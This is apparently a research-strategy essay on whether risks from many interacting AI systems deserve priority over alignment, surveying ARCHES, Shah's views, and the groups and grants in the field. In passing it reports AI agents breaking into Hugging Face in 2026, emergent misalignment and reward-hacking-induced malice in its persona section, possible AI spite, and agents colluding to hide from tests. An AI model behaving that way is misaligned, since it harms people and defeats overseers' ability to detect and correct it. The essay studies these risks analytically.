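One argument for giving multipolar scenarios priority is that the world will probably contain many powerful AI systems. Critch and Krueger call their version of this the multiplicity thesis. Suppose one organisation learns to delegate important work to a powerful AI system. Outsiders will demand a share of control because the system matters so much, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and other laboratories that see what the system can do will try to build their own.

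These incentives are real, but they don't guarantee independent powers. A million customers who rent the same AI from one firm have power only as long as the firm serves them. A leader that expected to dominate the world could refuse to sell access to its AI. Even a short lead might be decisive if attacks are quick, although the leading companies have recently been close together. None of this justifies much confidence in any particular probability.

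However, the argument for priority doesn't require a lasting multipolar outcome. A catastrophic war could break out during a race that one side would eventually have won. Demands to share control could also leave many people in charge of a single AI system, so research on combining what different people want could be useful even in a unipolar outcome. Raising the probability of many powers from 45% to 90% only doubles the expected value of preparing for them, while some other factors in that estimate could differ tenfold or more.

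### Would existing institutions cope?

Research on these failures would be less urgent if governments could manage them in the usual ways, even if aligned systems could still cause them. Critch and Krueger describe an optimistic and a pessimistic view. Optimists can point to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that banned a family of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Countries signed it only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. Optimists can also point to the engineers who agreed on the basic rules of the internet without a formal hierarchy.

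Pessimists can point to the First World War, when new weapons such as the machine gun had outpaced military tactics. Critch and Krueger also ask readers to imagine that in ten years half of all humans can suddenly think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might advance enormously, but pollution and attempts to seize power might also increase enormously.

Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, discussed these arguments in the Alignment Newsletter, his weekly summary of research in the field. He thought the risk from interactions between many people and many AI systems was perhaps as large as the risk from misalignment. He disagreed with Critch that it was much larger, arguing that governments, regulators and security services would already be working to prevent anything that could plausibly cause extinction. He later added that American institutions supply water and electricity, teach children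 to read and have avoided nuclear war, though he accepted that climate change was a point against him. He also said that basically all his arguments for optimism assume there will be no huge, sudden jump in capability.

Shah's optimism is reasonable if the dangerous period lasts decades, but much less so if it lasts two or three years. Fourteen years is quick for a treaty, but the leading AI model has recently changed about every seven weeks, so the lead would change about a hundred times during negotiations of that length. Critch and Krueger argue for preparing in either case, because a pessimistic forecast is most useful when it leads people to prevent the outcome. They don't predict which view will prove right.

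### Will companies do this work anyway?

Critch's case for priority relies heavily on commercial incentives. He told the Future of Life Institute that work on alignment won't be neglected, because companies can make money from AI that does what the customer wants. He also expected companies such as Uber, Google and Amazon to check that their products keep working when conditions change. He thought problems that are both difficult and unprofitable would be neglected, and his main example was getting AI systems with different owners to cooperate. A country can make Uber's and Waymo's cars follow the same rules on its roads, but no regulator can do this for AI systems around the world.

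In a later essay, Critch gave each of ten research areas a score out of ten for how much further work on it would help prevent risks on the scale of human extinction. He also scored how neglected each area was and how neglected he expected it to be in 2030. He calls the scores entirely subjective.

| Research area | What it studies | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
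| **Interpretability** | Making an AI's reasoning understandable to people | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| **Accountability** | Making AI systems and their makers answerable | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| **Computational social choice** | Turning many people's preferences into group decisions | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| **Human-robot interaction** | How people and machines work together | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| **Fairness** | Making automated decisions fair | 6 | 3 | 2 |
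| **Side-effect minimisation** | Preventing unintended damage during a task | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| **Agent foundations** | The basic theory of agents and decisions | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| **Multi-agent reinforcement learning** | Training several AI agents together | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| **Preference learning** | Teaching an AI what people want | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Robustness to new conditions** | Keeping an AI reliable when its surroundings change | 1 | 3 | 1 |

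Preference learning and robustness score lowest, largely because companies need them to sell products. But multi-agent reinforcement learning, the area most obviously about many AI systems, scores only 2. Critch expects companies to use it mostly to run fleets of fast-moving machines that could endanger people. Interpretability, which he classes as work on one person and one AI, gets one of the two highest scores. He thinks its most important use may be to let institutions inspect each other's AI systems, which would help them cooperate. The ranking therefore supports work that helps people and institutions oversee AI, but gives little support to research on multi-agent systems in general.

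Critch even considers contributions to alignment generally unhelpful, except for what they teach the researcher. He argues that they lead to powerful systems being released earlier, which leaves society less time to negotiate treaties. This would follow if developers always released a system once it reached a fixed level of reliability, because better research would then only speed up the release. But if developers weigh reliability against cost and speed, some of the improvement would make the released systems safer.

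His co-author disagrees with him about the incentives. In a comment on the Alignment Newsletter, Krueger wrote that economic incentives would not lead to alignment "being solved well-enough, soon enough". Shah replied that this worry was the source of his own estimate, a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from misalignment if people concerned about the long-term future did nothing extra to prevent it. ARCHES doesn't rank its research directions, so it doesn't settle the argument between its authors.

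Some of Critch's own arithmetic supports Krueger. If AI systems perform an operation a million times and a single failure would be a catastrophe, each operation must be about 99.99994% safe for there to be even a 55% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Customers might be happy with 99.9%, so they could stop paying for further improvements long before the systems were safe enough for society.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is also evidence for Krueger's side. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to control its agents, but hundreds of them still broke into another company. This makes it harder to assume that companies will solve alignment in time because it is profitable, though one incident doesn't show that alignment will remain unsolved.

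Companies also have some incentive to make their systems interact safely with other companies' systems. Customers wouldn't buy a self-driving car that kept colliding with other makers' cars, and a shopping agent that sellers distrusted would get bad deals. Critch's argument is strongest when the harm falls on people who are neither the company's customers nor its trading partners.

### Could conflict cause the worst suffering?

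The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* is an agenda for finding technical and political ways to avoid conflict between very powerful AI systems. The Center is especially concerned with s-risks, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. It thinks some of the largest s-risks come from agents that cause suffering deliberately, for example to carry out a threat.

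In his 2021 overview for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton assessed this work by its importance, tractability and neglectedness. He argued that catastrophic conflict is among the most plausible causes of astronomical suffering, which makes it especially important to people who prioritise reducing suffering. He thought conflict could matter a great deal to others too, because it could cause extinction, make other catastrophes more likely or waste resources that civilisation could have used well. But he accepted that the case is clearer for the first group.

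The strength of the case for priority depends on how one compares human extinction with astronomical suffering. If extinction is 100 times as likely, preventing astronomical suffering matters more only to someone who considers it more than 100 times as bad. Some people do, since an empty universe contains no suffering. Others would care more about losing everything good that humanity might have achieved.

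On tractability, Clifton argues that preventing only the worst conflicts should be easier than preventing them and getting everything else right as well. But he acknowledges that the best way to prevent such conflicts may still be to work on alignment or cooperation in general. He also acknowledges that limiting the damage after alignment has failed may be harder than making alignment less likely to fail.

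The Center wants to find ways to keep AI systems motivated to avoid catastrophic conflict even if they are otherwise misaligned. If possible, this would be more valuable than teaching them clever bargaining methods, because a system that badly wants a peaceful agreement might discover those methods by itself, as Clifton observed. This is a good reason to study how a wish to harm could arise in training. But a developer who can't control an AI's other goals may not be able to control this one either.

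### Does alignment have to come first?

The most obvious objection to giving multipolar scenarios priority is that a sufficiently powerful misaligned system could ruin any of the futures in the first table. Critch and Krueger partly agree, calling alignment the "first and simplest prerequisite" for bringing highly intelligent AI safely into society. Nobody is likely to manage many AI systems that serve many people without being able to make one AI serve one person.

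Even so, researchers can work on both problems at once. Suppose a good outcome requires that alignment succeeds and that the aligned systems then avoid disaster. If the chances of these are, for illustration, 90% and 60%, the overall chance is 54%. Adding one percentage point to the first raises the overall chance by 0.6 points, while adding one to the second raises it by 0.9. If the chances are instead 30% and 80%, adding a point to the first raises it by 0.8 points and adding one to the second raises it by 0.3. When the two improvements take the same resources, it is better to work on whichever part is more likely to fail.

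People who have thought hard about AI disagree about how likely misalignment is to cause a catastrophe. Shah had heard estimates ranging from below 1% to 80%. Someone who accepts the highest estimate should probably work on alignment, while someone who accepts the lowest has much more reason to worry about what happens once AI systems are aligned.

Critch and Krueger also argue that success with single systems can create a new danger. If a breakthrough lets an AI serve one person well, several companies may quickly release such systems to different customers. The research would help later studies of how the systems interact, but the systems would be interacting before anyone had done those studies. Society usually learns from premature releases, but it couldn't learn from one that caused human extinction.

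### Could aligned AI systems solve it later?

Kosoy thought that people with aligned AI could leave the study of cooperation to it. Clifton's best reply was that early systems might make commitments that their successors could not undo. Critch gives another reason not to wait, at least for questions about how to combine many people's interests. He calls leaving these questions to future AI "a terrible idea", because people who hadn't studied them would be less able to judge whether the AI's answers were reasonable.

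In the interview, he also describes a plan to build a superintelligent adviser, align it with its creator, and then ask it how to organise society. He calls the plan mathematically valid but doubts that anyone would get as far as asking, because he expects political tensions to rise as powerful institutions get close to building such a system. Each institution would want the adviser to share that institution's values, so the plan would encourage the race it was supposed to make harmless.

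Political change also takes time, even when the advice is good. Critch thinks the most useful thing computer scientists can do is anticipate what the public will demand of AI over the next 10 to 30 years and show that companies could meet those demands. A company can plausibly tell lawmakers that their rule is impossible to follow if the necessary technique is ten years away, but much less plausibly if researchers have already published it. AI assistants might find the technique in a week, but they couldn't make a parliament or a rival government trust it that quickly.

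These replies support early work on institutions, and on anything that developers must decide before their first powerful systems start bargaining. They give less support for early work on abstract problems whose solutions nobody will need until later. The objection also applies to alignment, because one plan is to align fairly limited systems first and use them to align their successors. If that plan works, people could leave much of the later work on both problems to AI. They would still have to align the first systems themselves, which is a good reason to prioritize that work.

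### Could the work do harm?

A more troubling objection is that research on cooperation might make things worse. Critch thinks the most promising research on multi-agent learning would help independently trained systems cooperate, because this could prevent wars that also harm people. But he warns that the same methods could help machines cooperate in ways that exclude humans and eventually replace them. As mentioned earlier, work on patient agents and on safe Pareto improvements carries similar risks.

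Critch and Krueger discuss possible harms for each of their 29 research directions, and say that leaving out every direction with side effects would have produced "a very empty document". For example, one direction is to let two institutions share control of their AI systems, so that each can stop the other from taking reckless risks. But if society came to depend on such a system, anybody who gained access to its off switch could threaten to shut it down.

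One possible reply is that researchers can choose work that is harder to misuse. Tests that reveal when agents collude, or tools that let people inspect an AI's reasoning, seem safer than training agents to reach agreements more efficiently. They still carry risk, because developers and agents can learn from a published test what to hide. Alignment research can also backfire, if a dictator uses an obedient AI or if companies become less careful because they trust their systems to obey. The possibility of harm is therefore a reason to judge projects individually rather than to reject the whole field.

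### An illustrative calculation

The considerations so far can be combined in a rough estimate of what one extra researcher would achieve. Suppose that doubling the number of people who work on a problem would avert a certain share of the risk. One more person in a field of 50 brings it a fiftieth of the way to doubling, so the reduction in risk is roughly

chance that the situation arises × chance of catastrophe if it does × share averted by doubling the field ÷ people already in the field

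All the numbers below are invented, except that the 10% chance of catastrophe from misalignment is Shah's.

| | Chance of the situation | Chance of catastrophe in it | Share averted by doubling | People in the field | Risk averted by one more person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alignment** | 100% | 10% | 10% | 1,000 | 10 in a million |
| **Multipolar failures** | 50% | 10% | 2% | 50 | 20 in a million |
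| **Same, if many powers are less likely** | 20% | 10% | 2% | 50 | 8 in a million |
| **Same, if the problem is harder** | 50% | 10% | 0.5% | 50 | 5 in a million |
| **Same, if more people work on it** | 50% | 10% | 2% | 200 | 5 in a million |

With the first set of numbers, an extra person does twice as much good by working on multipolar failures as on alignment. A moderate change to any one of the three factors reverses this. Nobody knows these quantities to within a factor of three, so the calculation can't show which field deserves priority. Somebody who expects many powers can therefore still reasonably choose alignment.

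Shah made a similar comparison. He thought the two kinds of risk were about equally important, but that people who share his concern for the long-term future were putting 10 to 100 times as much effort into alignment. By the formula, the smaller field would be the better choice unless doubling the effort on alignment averted more than 10 to 100 times as much risk as doubling the effort in the smaller field.

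He did expect a unit of effort to achieve more in alignment, because it is one fairly well-defined technical problem, while the broader risks require expertise in many different subjects. He also expected governance and regulation to contribute more than technical research to solving problems between many parties, as they had in the past. He ended up unsure which area to recommend to people with technical skills, but leaned towards AI governance for people with more general skills.

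The possibility of harm affects the calculation differently, because it can make the share averted negative. The 2% in the table might represent a 60% chance that doubling the field averts 5% of the risk and a 40% chance that it adds 2.5%. If the chance of harm rises to two in three, the expected benefit is zero. Above that, doubling the field would add risk on average, so it would be better to keep the field small. Checking whether the work helps at all is therefore more urgent than estimating the exact probability of a multipolar outcome.

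### Is the work still neglected in 2026?

The claims about neglect are several years old, and it would be wrong to say now that hardly anyone works on the subject. In 2021, Clifton wrote that there was very little work on catastrophic failures of cooperation between aligned systems, compared with work on alignment, though he noted that interest was growing. Since then, the Cooperative AI Foundation has published its catalogue, and Google DeepMind has announced its funding call for research on multi-agent safety.

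But growth in one field doesn't by itself show that it has become less neglected than another. In the example above, multipolar work loses its advantage if its field grows from 50 people to 200 while alignment stays at 1,000. If alignment also grows fourfold, an extra person still does twice as much good in multipolar work.

The new money also counts against the simplest version of Critch's argument, since a commercial developer is now helping to pay for research on how AI agents interact. But companies have an obvious reason to study groups of agents that they run themselves or sell to customers. If the new research concentrates on those, it may do little for bargaining between AI systems that serve hostile states. No company could easily sell a solution to that problem, so if Critch is right about incentives, it will probably stay neglected even as multi-agent safety as a whole attracts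 more money.

Even less work goes into preventing the worst suffering. Clifton reported that there was very little technical research outside the Center on preventing the kinds of misalignment that would lead to vast suffering. He expected that to remain true for the foreseeable future because few people who work on AI safety share the Center's priorities. More funding for multi-agent research would not necessarily lead more of them to share those priorities.

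## How the work is divided among research groups and funders

Nine groups conduct or fund much of the research on multipolar scenarios. Most are small, and several have changed direction since 2024, so their best-known publications may not reflect their current work.

The Center on Long-Term Risk studies conflict between AI systems, and the Cooperative AI Foundation mostly pays academics to study how such systems could cooperate. Vincent Conitzer's Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL), at Carnegie Mellon University, works on the game theory behind both. The Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) in Prague, led by Jan Kulveit, studies how AI systems and human institutions affect each other. Google DeepMind studies networks of agents, and Forethought studies the problems that would remain even if alignment succeeded.

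The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) advises governments and other decision-makers. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 2025 was its most productive year for research, and it plans a larger presence in Washington. The Foresight Institute, an American nonprofit, funds work on collusion and bargaining between agents. According to its *Request for Proposals*, it prefers prototypes that people can test over pure theory.

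AI Impacts has the least visible role today. Its list of multipolar research projects is eleven years old, and neither the Cooperative AI Foundation nor the Foresight Institute names AI Impacts as a recipient of multi-agent grants.

| Group | What it studies | Motive | Methods | Example of its work | Staff or money, where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Center on Long-Term Risk** | Conflict between AI systems; malicious model personas | Preventing suffering on a vast scale | Game theory, experiments on language models | Agenda on safe Pareto improvements (2026) | 9 staff; sought $400,000 for 2026 |
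| **Cooperative AI Foundation** | Failures of cooperation among many agents | Making AI cooperate for everyone's benefit | Grants, fellowships, its own research | *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) | 11 staff; $15 million from its first funder |
| **FOCAL** | Bargaining between capable agents | Avoiding catastrophic failures of cooperation | Decision theory and game theory | Later versions of safe Pareto improvements (2026) | $3 million pledge and a $500,000 grant |
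| **ACS** | Gradual loss of human influence | Keeping institutions responsive to people | Concepts, history, simple models | *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) | – |
| **Forethought** | Concentrated power and very rapid change | Preparing for problems that alignment won't solve | Conceptual research and forecasting | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) | Sought $3.9 million |
| **Google DeepMind** | Networks of agents that could add up to AGI | Catching dangers that tests of single models miss | System design, security research, grants | *AI Agent Traps*, on attacks against agents | Shares in a call for up to $10 million |
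| **Foresight Institute** | Collusion and bargaining among agents and people | Making their interactions safe | Grants | Year-round call for proposals | $4.5–5.5 million a year in total grants |
| **GovAI** | Decisions about advanced AI | Helping decision-makers | Policy research and training | Annual report for 2025 | – |
| **AI Impacts** | How AI may develop | Improving forecasts | Historical data and surveys | List of multipolar research projects (2015) | – |

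### What Oxford lost

Two Oxford institutes that worked on the long-term future have closed. According to Longterm Wiki, the Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2005, grew from three researchers to about 50, and closed in 2024. Bostrom directed it and wrote *Superintelligence* there. The Global Priorities Institute, where philosophers and economists studied how to compare different ways of improving the world, closed in 2025.

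Some of the closed institutes' work has moved elsewhere. GovAI, for example, was once part of the Future of Humanity Institute. But the closures removed a place inside a university where philosophers, economists and computer scientists could argue about whether AI would produce one winner or many, without having a policy to promote. They also removed potential critics, whom small groups with unusual views of the future need nearby. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) said it had moved to London partly to work with researchers there and in Oxford, and its staff gave talks at both institutes that year.

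Forethought now does some of this broader research. One of its papers, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), argues that a good outcome depends on more than alignment. It predicts that AI will compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. At ten times the historical speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Aligned AI could help people cope with this pace, but some problems would arrive before it did, and rivals would have to agree to share power before one of them became powerful enough not to need an agreement. The paper recommends spreading data centres and chip production across several democracies and keeping advanced AI available to many parties, which would favour a multipolar outcome, at least among democracies.

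Forethought sought $3.9 million in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), partly to work on preventing coups that use AI. At the time, it had enough money to run its existing programme until mid-December 2026.

### How the Center on Long-Term Risk got its name and lost its director

The Center on Long-Term Risk began in July 2013 as a group of volunteers called the Foundational Research Institute. It spent $28,422 in 2014, according to the center's *Transparency*. It belonged to a Swiss charity, the Effective Altruism Foundation, until it became an independent British charity at the end of 2021.

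The group renamed itself the Center on Long-Term Risk in March 2020. Its staff thought the old name was confusing and too grand for such a small group, and "institute" is a protected term in Britain. They kept the word "suffering" in the tagline but left it out of the name because academics tended to associate it with charity work or activism. The center also adopted a new strategy of building a research community that would reduce s-risks. It hired Jesse Clifton as research director and published his agenda on conflict between AI systems.

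Clifton resigned as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk in January 2025 because he no longer believed he could tell whether the work helped. In *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* (2025), he wrote that arguments over the previous year had increasingly convinced him that people are "clueless" about whether attempts to reduce s-risk lower or raise expected suffering.

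To see how this differs from ordinary uncertainty, suppose a project lowers the risk of a catastrophe by two in a million if AI companies respond in one way, and raises it by three in a million if they respond in another. The project helps on average only if the better response is more than 60% likely. Someone who thinks it is 70% likely should go ahead, but someone whose evidence fits anything from 40% to 80% equally well has no good reason to call the project helpful or harmful.

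The three other conceptual researchers at the Center had come to a similar view, though the rest of the staff and the board had not. One of the three was DiGiovanni, who now leads its work on safe Pareto improvements. That role is fairly consistent with his view, since much of his agenda is about finding out when promoting these improvements would backfire.

Clifton thought the problem might apply to any attempt to improve the total welfare of the future, not just multipolar research, and he wasn't confident that animal welfare, his new field, avoided it. His argument is therefore a poor reason to switch from multipolar work to alignment. Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, who took over from him, accepted that long-term consequences are hard to predict but thought the Center's mission should continue. They began research on "strategic readiness", which means working out when an intervention is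 safe enough to use.

Taylor left for Forethought at the end of August 2025, after six months as interim research director. In *Summer Update 2025*, Taylor (2025) wrote that she was leaving largely over an ethical disagreement, as she does not share the Center's special emphasis on suffering. Cook has led the Center since then, with Niels Warncke in charge of its experiments.

### From conflict to model personas

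In early 2025 the Center on Long-Term Risk wanted to become known for one kind of experimental research that AI companies would find useful. Its *2025 Plans* describes three candidates: the personas that models develop, the behaviour of models in long interactions with each other, and AI assistants for strategic research. The Center chose personas, although research on interactions was closer to its earlier work on conflict.

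A persona is a stable pattern of traits, such as honesty or malice, that a model shows in many situations. Training can change it by accident. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start to behave maliciously in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and Warncke was a lead author of the paper that first described it. The Center on Long-Term Risk later helped show that training a model on examples of cheating at tasks can have the same effect, and so can training it on data that contains no misbehaviour.

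The Center also led work on a simple countermeasure called inoculation prompting. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model can learn to behave this way when asked instead of doing so unprompted. They remove the instruction after training. According to the Center, Anthropic found that this can prevent the wider misalignment that results from learning to cheat.

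Some of the apparent benefit of inoculation prompting may arise because a model can learn to connect a behaviour with any instruction present during training, even an irrelevant one, and then behave differently when that instruction is gone. The Center on Long-Term Risk discussed this problem in a 2026 post, *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. A fair test therefore has to compare inoculation with an unrelated instruction as well as with no instruction.

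This work is relevant to conflict because training might make models spiteful. Suppose a model trains only on games in which the two players' payoffs add up to 10. Any gain for the model is an equal loss for its rival, so a model that maximizes its own payoff makes the same choices as a spiteful model that minimizes its rival's. If the options were instead 5 for each player, or 4 for the model and nothing for its rival, the first model would take the 5 and the spiteful one would take the 4. The Center has studied whether training on fixed-total games makes models spiteful, but it had not published the results when it reviewed its work in December 2025.

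This research brings the Center on Long-Term Risk closer to ordinary alignment work. A model that became spiteful by accident is misaligned, and it would be dangerous whether it ruled the world alone or negotiated with rivals. Safe Pareto improvements are more relevant to a world where every AI is aligned with its principal, but fewer people work on them. The Center's *Team* page lists four empirical researchers and two conceptual ones. Of its eight summer fellows in 2026, six worked on personas and one on safe Pareto improvements. In its summer update, the Center acknowledged that "very limited capacity" was holding back its work on safe Pareto improvements, and said it would narrow its persona research to malevolent personas.

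The Center asked donors for $400,000 for 2026 to pay for computing, keep a year's spending in reserve, and hire one to three empirical researchers, a researcher on strategic readiness and a community coordinator. By the summer it had gained one empirical researcher, but another had gone on a sabbatical that might become permanent. It planned a four-week online course in August to find more people to work on safe Pareto improvements and to try out potential staff. In 2023, a funding shortfall had forced the Center to cut its budget significantly.

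### The Cooperative AI Foundation and its grants

The Cooperative AI Foundation announced its plans in a May 2021 commentary in *Nature*, with a promise of $15 million from a Swiss nonprofit then called the Center for Emerging Risk Research. The nonprofit renamed itself Polaris Ventures in 2022 and is now Macroscopic Ventures. According to EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*, it had about $200 million in assets in July 2022 and had committed $3 million to Carnegie Mellon in 2021 to help set up FOCAL.

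The Cooperative AI Foundation supports research on "cooperative intelligence", the skills that help people, machines and organisations cooperate. It looks for work that would matter over the next 10 to 20 years or longer and that nobody else is likely to do. Many of these skills can also do harm, since a binding commitment can back a threat as well as a promise, so the foundation prefers research that advances cooperation more than it advances deception or coercion.

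These are some of its grants.

| Recipient | Subject | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| **FOCAL, Carnegie Mellon** | Game theory for cooperation between advanced agents | $500,000 |
| **Stanford** | How people judge whether an agent helped or hindered | $500,000 |
| **Washington and Berkeley** | Negotiation and deception by language models | $450,000 |
| **Michigan** | Measuring how cooperative an agent is | $347,424 |
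| **Washington** | How norms emerge among self-interested agents | $293,574 |
| **Center on Long-Term Risk** | How models acquire goals such as spite | £74,344 |
| **Uppsala** | Measuring an AI's ability to coerce | 639,830 kronor |
| **Stockholm International Peace Research Institute** | Risks to peace from interacting AI agents | 373,000 kronor |

The Cooperative AI Foundation published lists in December 2024 and July 2025 that contain 17 grants, worth about $3.7 million in total. Fifteen went to universities. The two grants most directly concerned with international security, in Uppsala and Stockholm, come to about $100,000, less than 3% of the total. The lists leave out four grants from 2025 that the foundation had not yet described.

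One of the smaller grants paid for a contest at a machine learning conference in 2023. Teams had to build agents that could cooperate with unfamiliar partners, which Stastny and colleagues' agents had failed to do. The contest drew 672 entries from 117 teams and cost $134,175, or about $1,150 a team. It probably got more attention from machine learning researchers than another theoretical paper would have.

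Interest in the field is growing. For 2026, 240 people applied for the Cooperative AI Foundation's doctoral fellowships, 35% more than the year before, and 14 got one (Cooperative AI Foundation, *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, 2026). The foundation also appointed its first chief executive, Brigit Goebelbecker from the UK's AI Security Institute, who starts in October (Fernández Ashman, *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, 2026).

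### The $10 million call

On 11 June 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) invited proposals for research on large groups of AI agents with different owners. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, supports the call. The funders offer up to $10 million altogether, nearly three times the value of the 17 grants above.

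The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) describes four areas of research. The first is building realistic test environments, such as virtual marketplaces. The second is the science of agent networks, including how a group acquires abilities that its members lack and how it becomes unstable. The third is testing the systems that let agents prove their identity, build a reputation and make commitments. The fourth is oversight, or ways to monitor agents already in use and limit the harm they do together.

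Small grants are worth up to $300,000 and large ones up to $1 million, over one or two years. At the maximum amounts, the whole fund could pay for 10 large grants or 33 small ones. Companies can take part but can't lead a project, and grants can't fund lobbying. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists "philanthropic fit" among the criteria, so applicants should explain why commercial interests are unlikely to solve their problem. Applications closed in August, and the funders expected to announce awards in the autumn. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Blog* listed no awards as of October.

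ARIA already had its own programme in this area, Scaling Trust. Its premise is that AI agents will need to make large numbers of secure contracts with strangers, without a trusted company as intermediary. Such contracts could get the two laboratories out of their prisoner's dilemma, but they could also help two sellers enforce a high price. If ARIA succeeds, somebody will have to decide which contracts agents are not allowed to make. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists an "Arena" as another part of the programme, with funding still open.

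The call addresses the worry that companies would study only the agents they run themselves, but its four areas fit commercial networks better than military ones. For example, a virtual marketplace is well suited to studying price-fixing but is a poor model of two governments whose AI systems are negotiating under threat of war.

Alignment research still gets more money from comparable funders than research on multipolar scenarios does. According to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*, the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has £27 million for about 60 projects. ARIA and Schmidt Sciences also support the Alignment Project.

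### Shared people and shared money

Several of these groups depend on the same people. Clifton now works on grants at Macroscopic Ventures, which has funded the Center on Long-Term Risk, the Cooperative AI Foundation and FOCAL. He is also a trustee of the Center and the foundation, which has given the Center a grant. Jonas Vollmer, who co-founded the Center in 2013 and still advises it, later co-founded Macroscopic. Conitzer advises the foundation and runs FOCAL, which the foundation helped fund. FOCAL's assistant director, Oesterheld, used to work at the Center and still mentors its fellows.

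Lewis Hammond, the foundation's research director and the first author of its catalogue of risks, was also a summer fellow at the Center in 2021, and Alan Chan, the second author, was one in 2022. Stastny and Lyzhov, who led the experiment on conflicting ideas of fairness, were fellows in 2020. This is a strong record for a fellowship that takes about ten people a year, but it also means that these groups provide less independent confirmation of each other's views than one might expect from their number.

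The Center, the foundation and FOCAL agree that bargaining failures are important. Their agreement is stronger evidence than one group's view, but weaker than three views reached independently. Suppose three researchers are each right about a yes-or-no question 70% of the time, and all three answer yes. If they worked independently and both answers were equally likely at the start, there is a 93% chance that they are right. If two of them learned the answer from the third, the chance is still 70%.

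Companies also have a large presence. Of the foundation's six trustees, Allan Dafoe and Thore Graepel work at Google DeepMind, and Eric Horvitz is Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Dafoe is also president of GovAI. Eric and Wendy Schmidt's philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, manages the joint call, and Eric Schmidt co-wrote the proposal for mutual AI sabotage. The three papers that inspired the call all came from organisations that are now funding it.

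Macroscopic has a different conflict of interest. According to EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*, it gave away about $30 million in 2025 and had invested in two early funding rounds at Anthropic. Its ability to pay for research on AI risk may therefore depend partly on Anthropic's success. That doesn't show that the conflict has influenced any result, and a funder with no knowledge of AI companies might choose worse projects.

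Such ties are hard to avoid in a field where few people know the subject. Trustees can stay out of decisions about their own employers, and most of the foundation's grants go to university researchers, who can publish unwelcome results. Clifton's resignation is also reassuring, because the most damaging public criticism of the Center's mission came from the person running it. The greater danger is probably a shared blind spot, since an applicant who thinks the whole approach is mistaken has few other places to ask for money. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *About us* also lists Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its donors, which gives the Center some protection if Macroscopic loses interest.

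### Work without a clear owner

No group in the table has made bargaining between the AI systems of hostile states its main subject. Defence researchers at RAND and CNAS study how states compete, and the Center on Long-Term Risk studies how artificial agents bargain. The Stockholm grant funded only an initial study, partly meant to make diplomats aware of the problem.

There is also no obvious group to study whether a multipolar world would last. Epoch AI measures the gaps between commercial models, but someone would still have to estimate the attack and defence times in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model. The Future of Humanity Institute would have been a natural place for the philosophical half of this work, but the measurements require people who understand cybersecurity.

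Research on the long-run economics of copied minds relies heavily on Hanson, whose book is ten years old. Forethought plans to work on the rights of digital beings, which could include whether a copied mind gets a vote. Nobody has clearly taken responsibility for studying what happens to wages and ownership if people can copy workers that are not emulations of humans.

Kulveit and colleagues proposed ways to measure gradual disempowerment, but collecting the figures every year is a job for a statistical office rather than a small research group. Governments may be reluctant to publish a measure of their citizens' declining influence.

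It is also unclear who should check whether research on cooperation does more good than harm. The Cooperative AI Foundation considers this question before it awards a grant, and the Center's work on strategic readiness is meant to answer it for the Center's own projects. Both groups are judging work they want to succeed. An outside reviewer would be more independent, but most people who know enough to do the job have worked for one of these groups or taken money from their funders.
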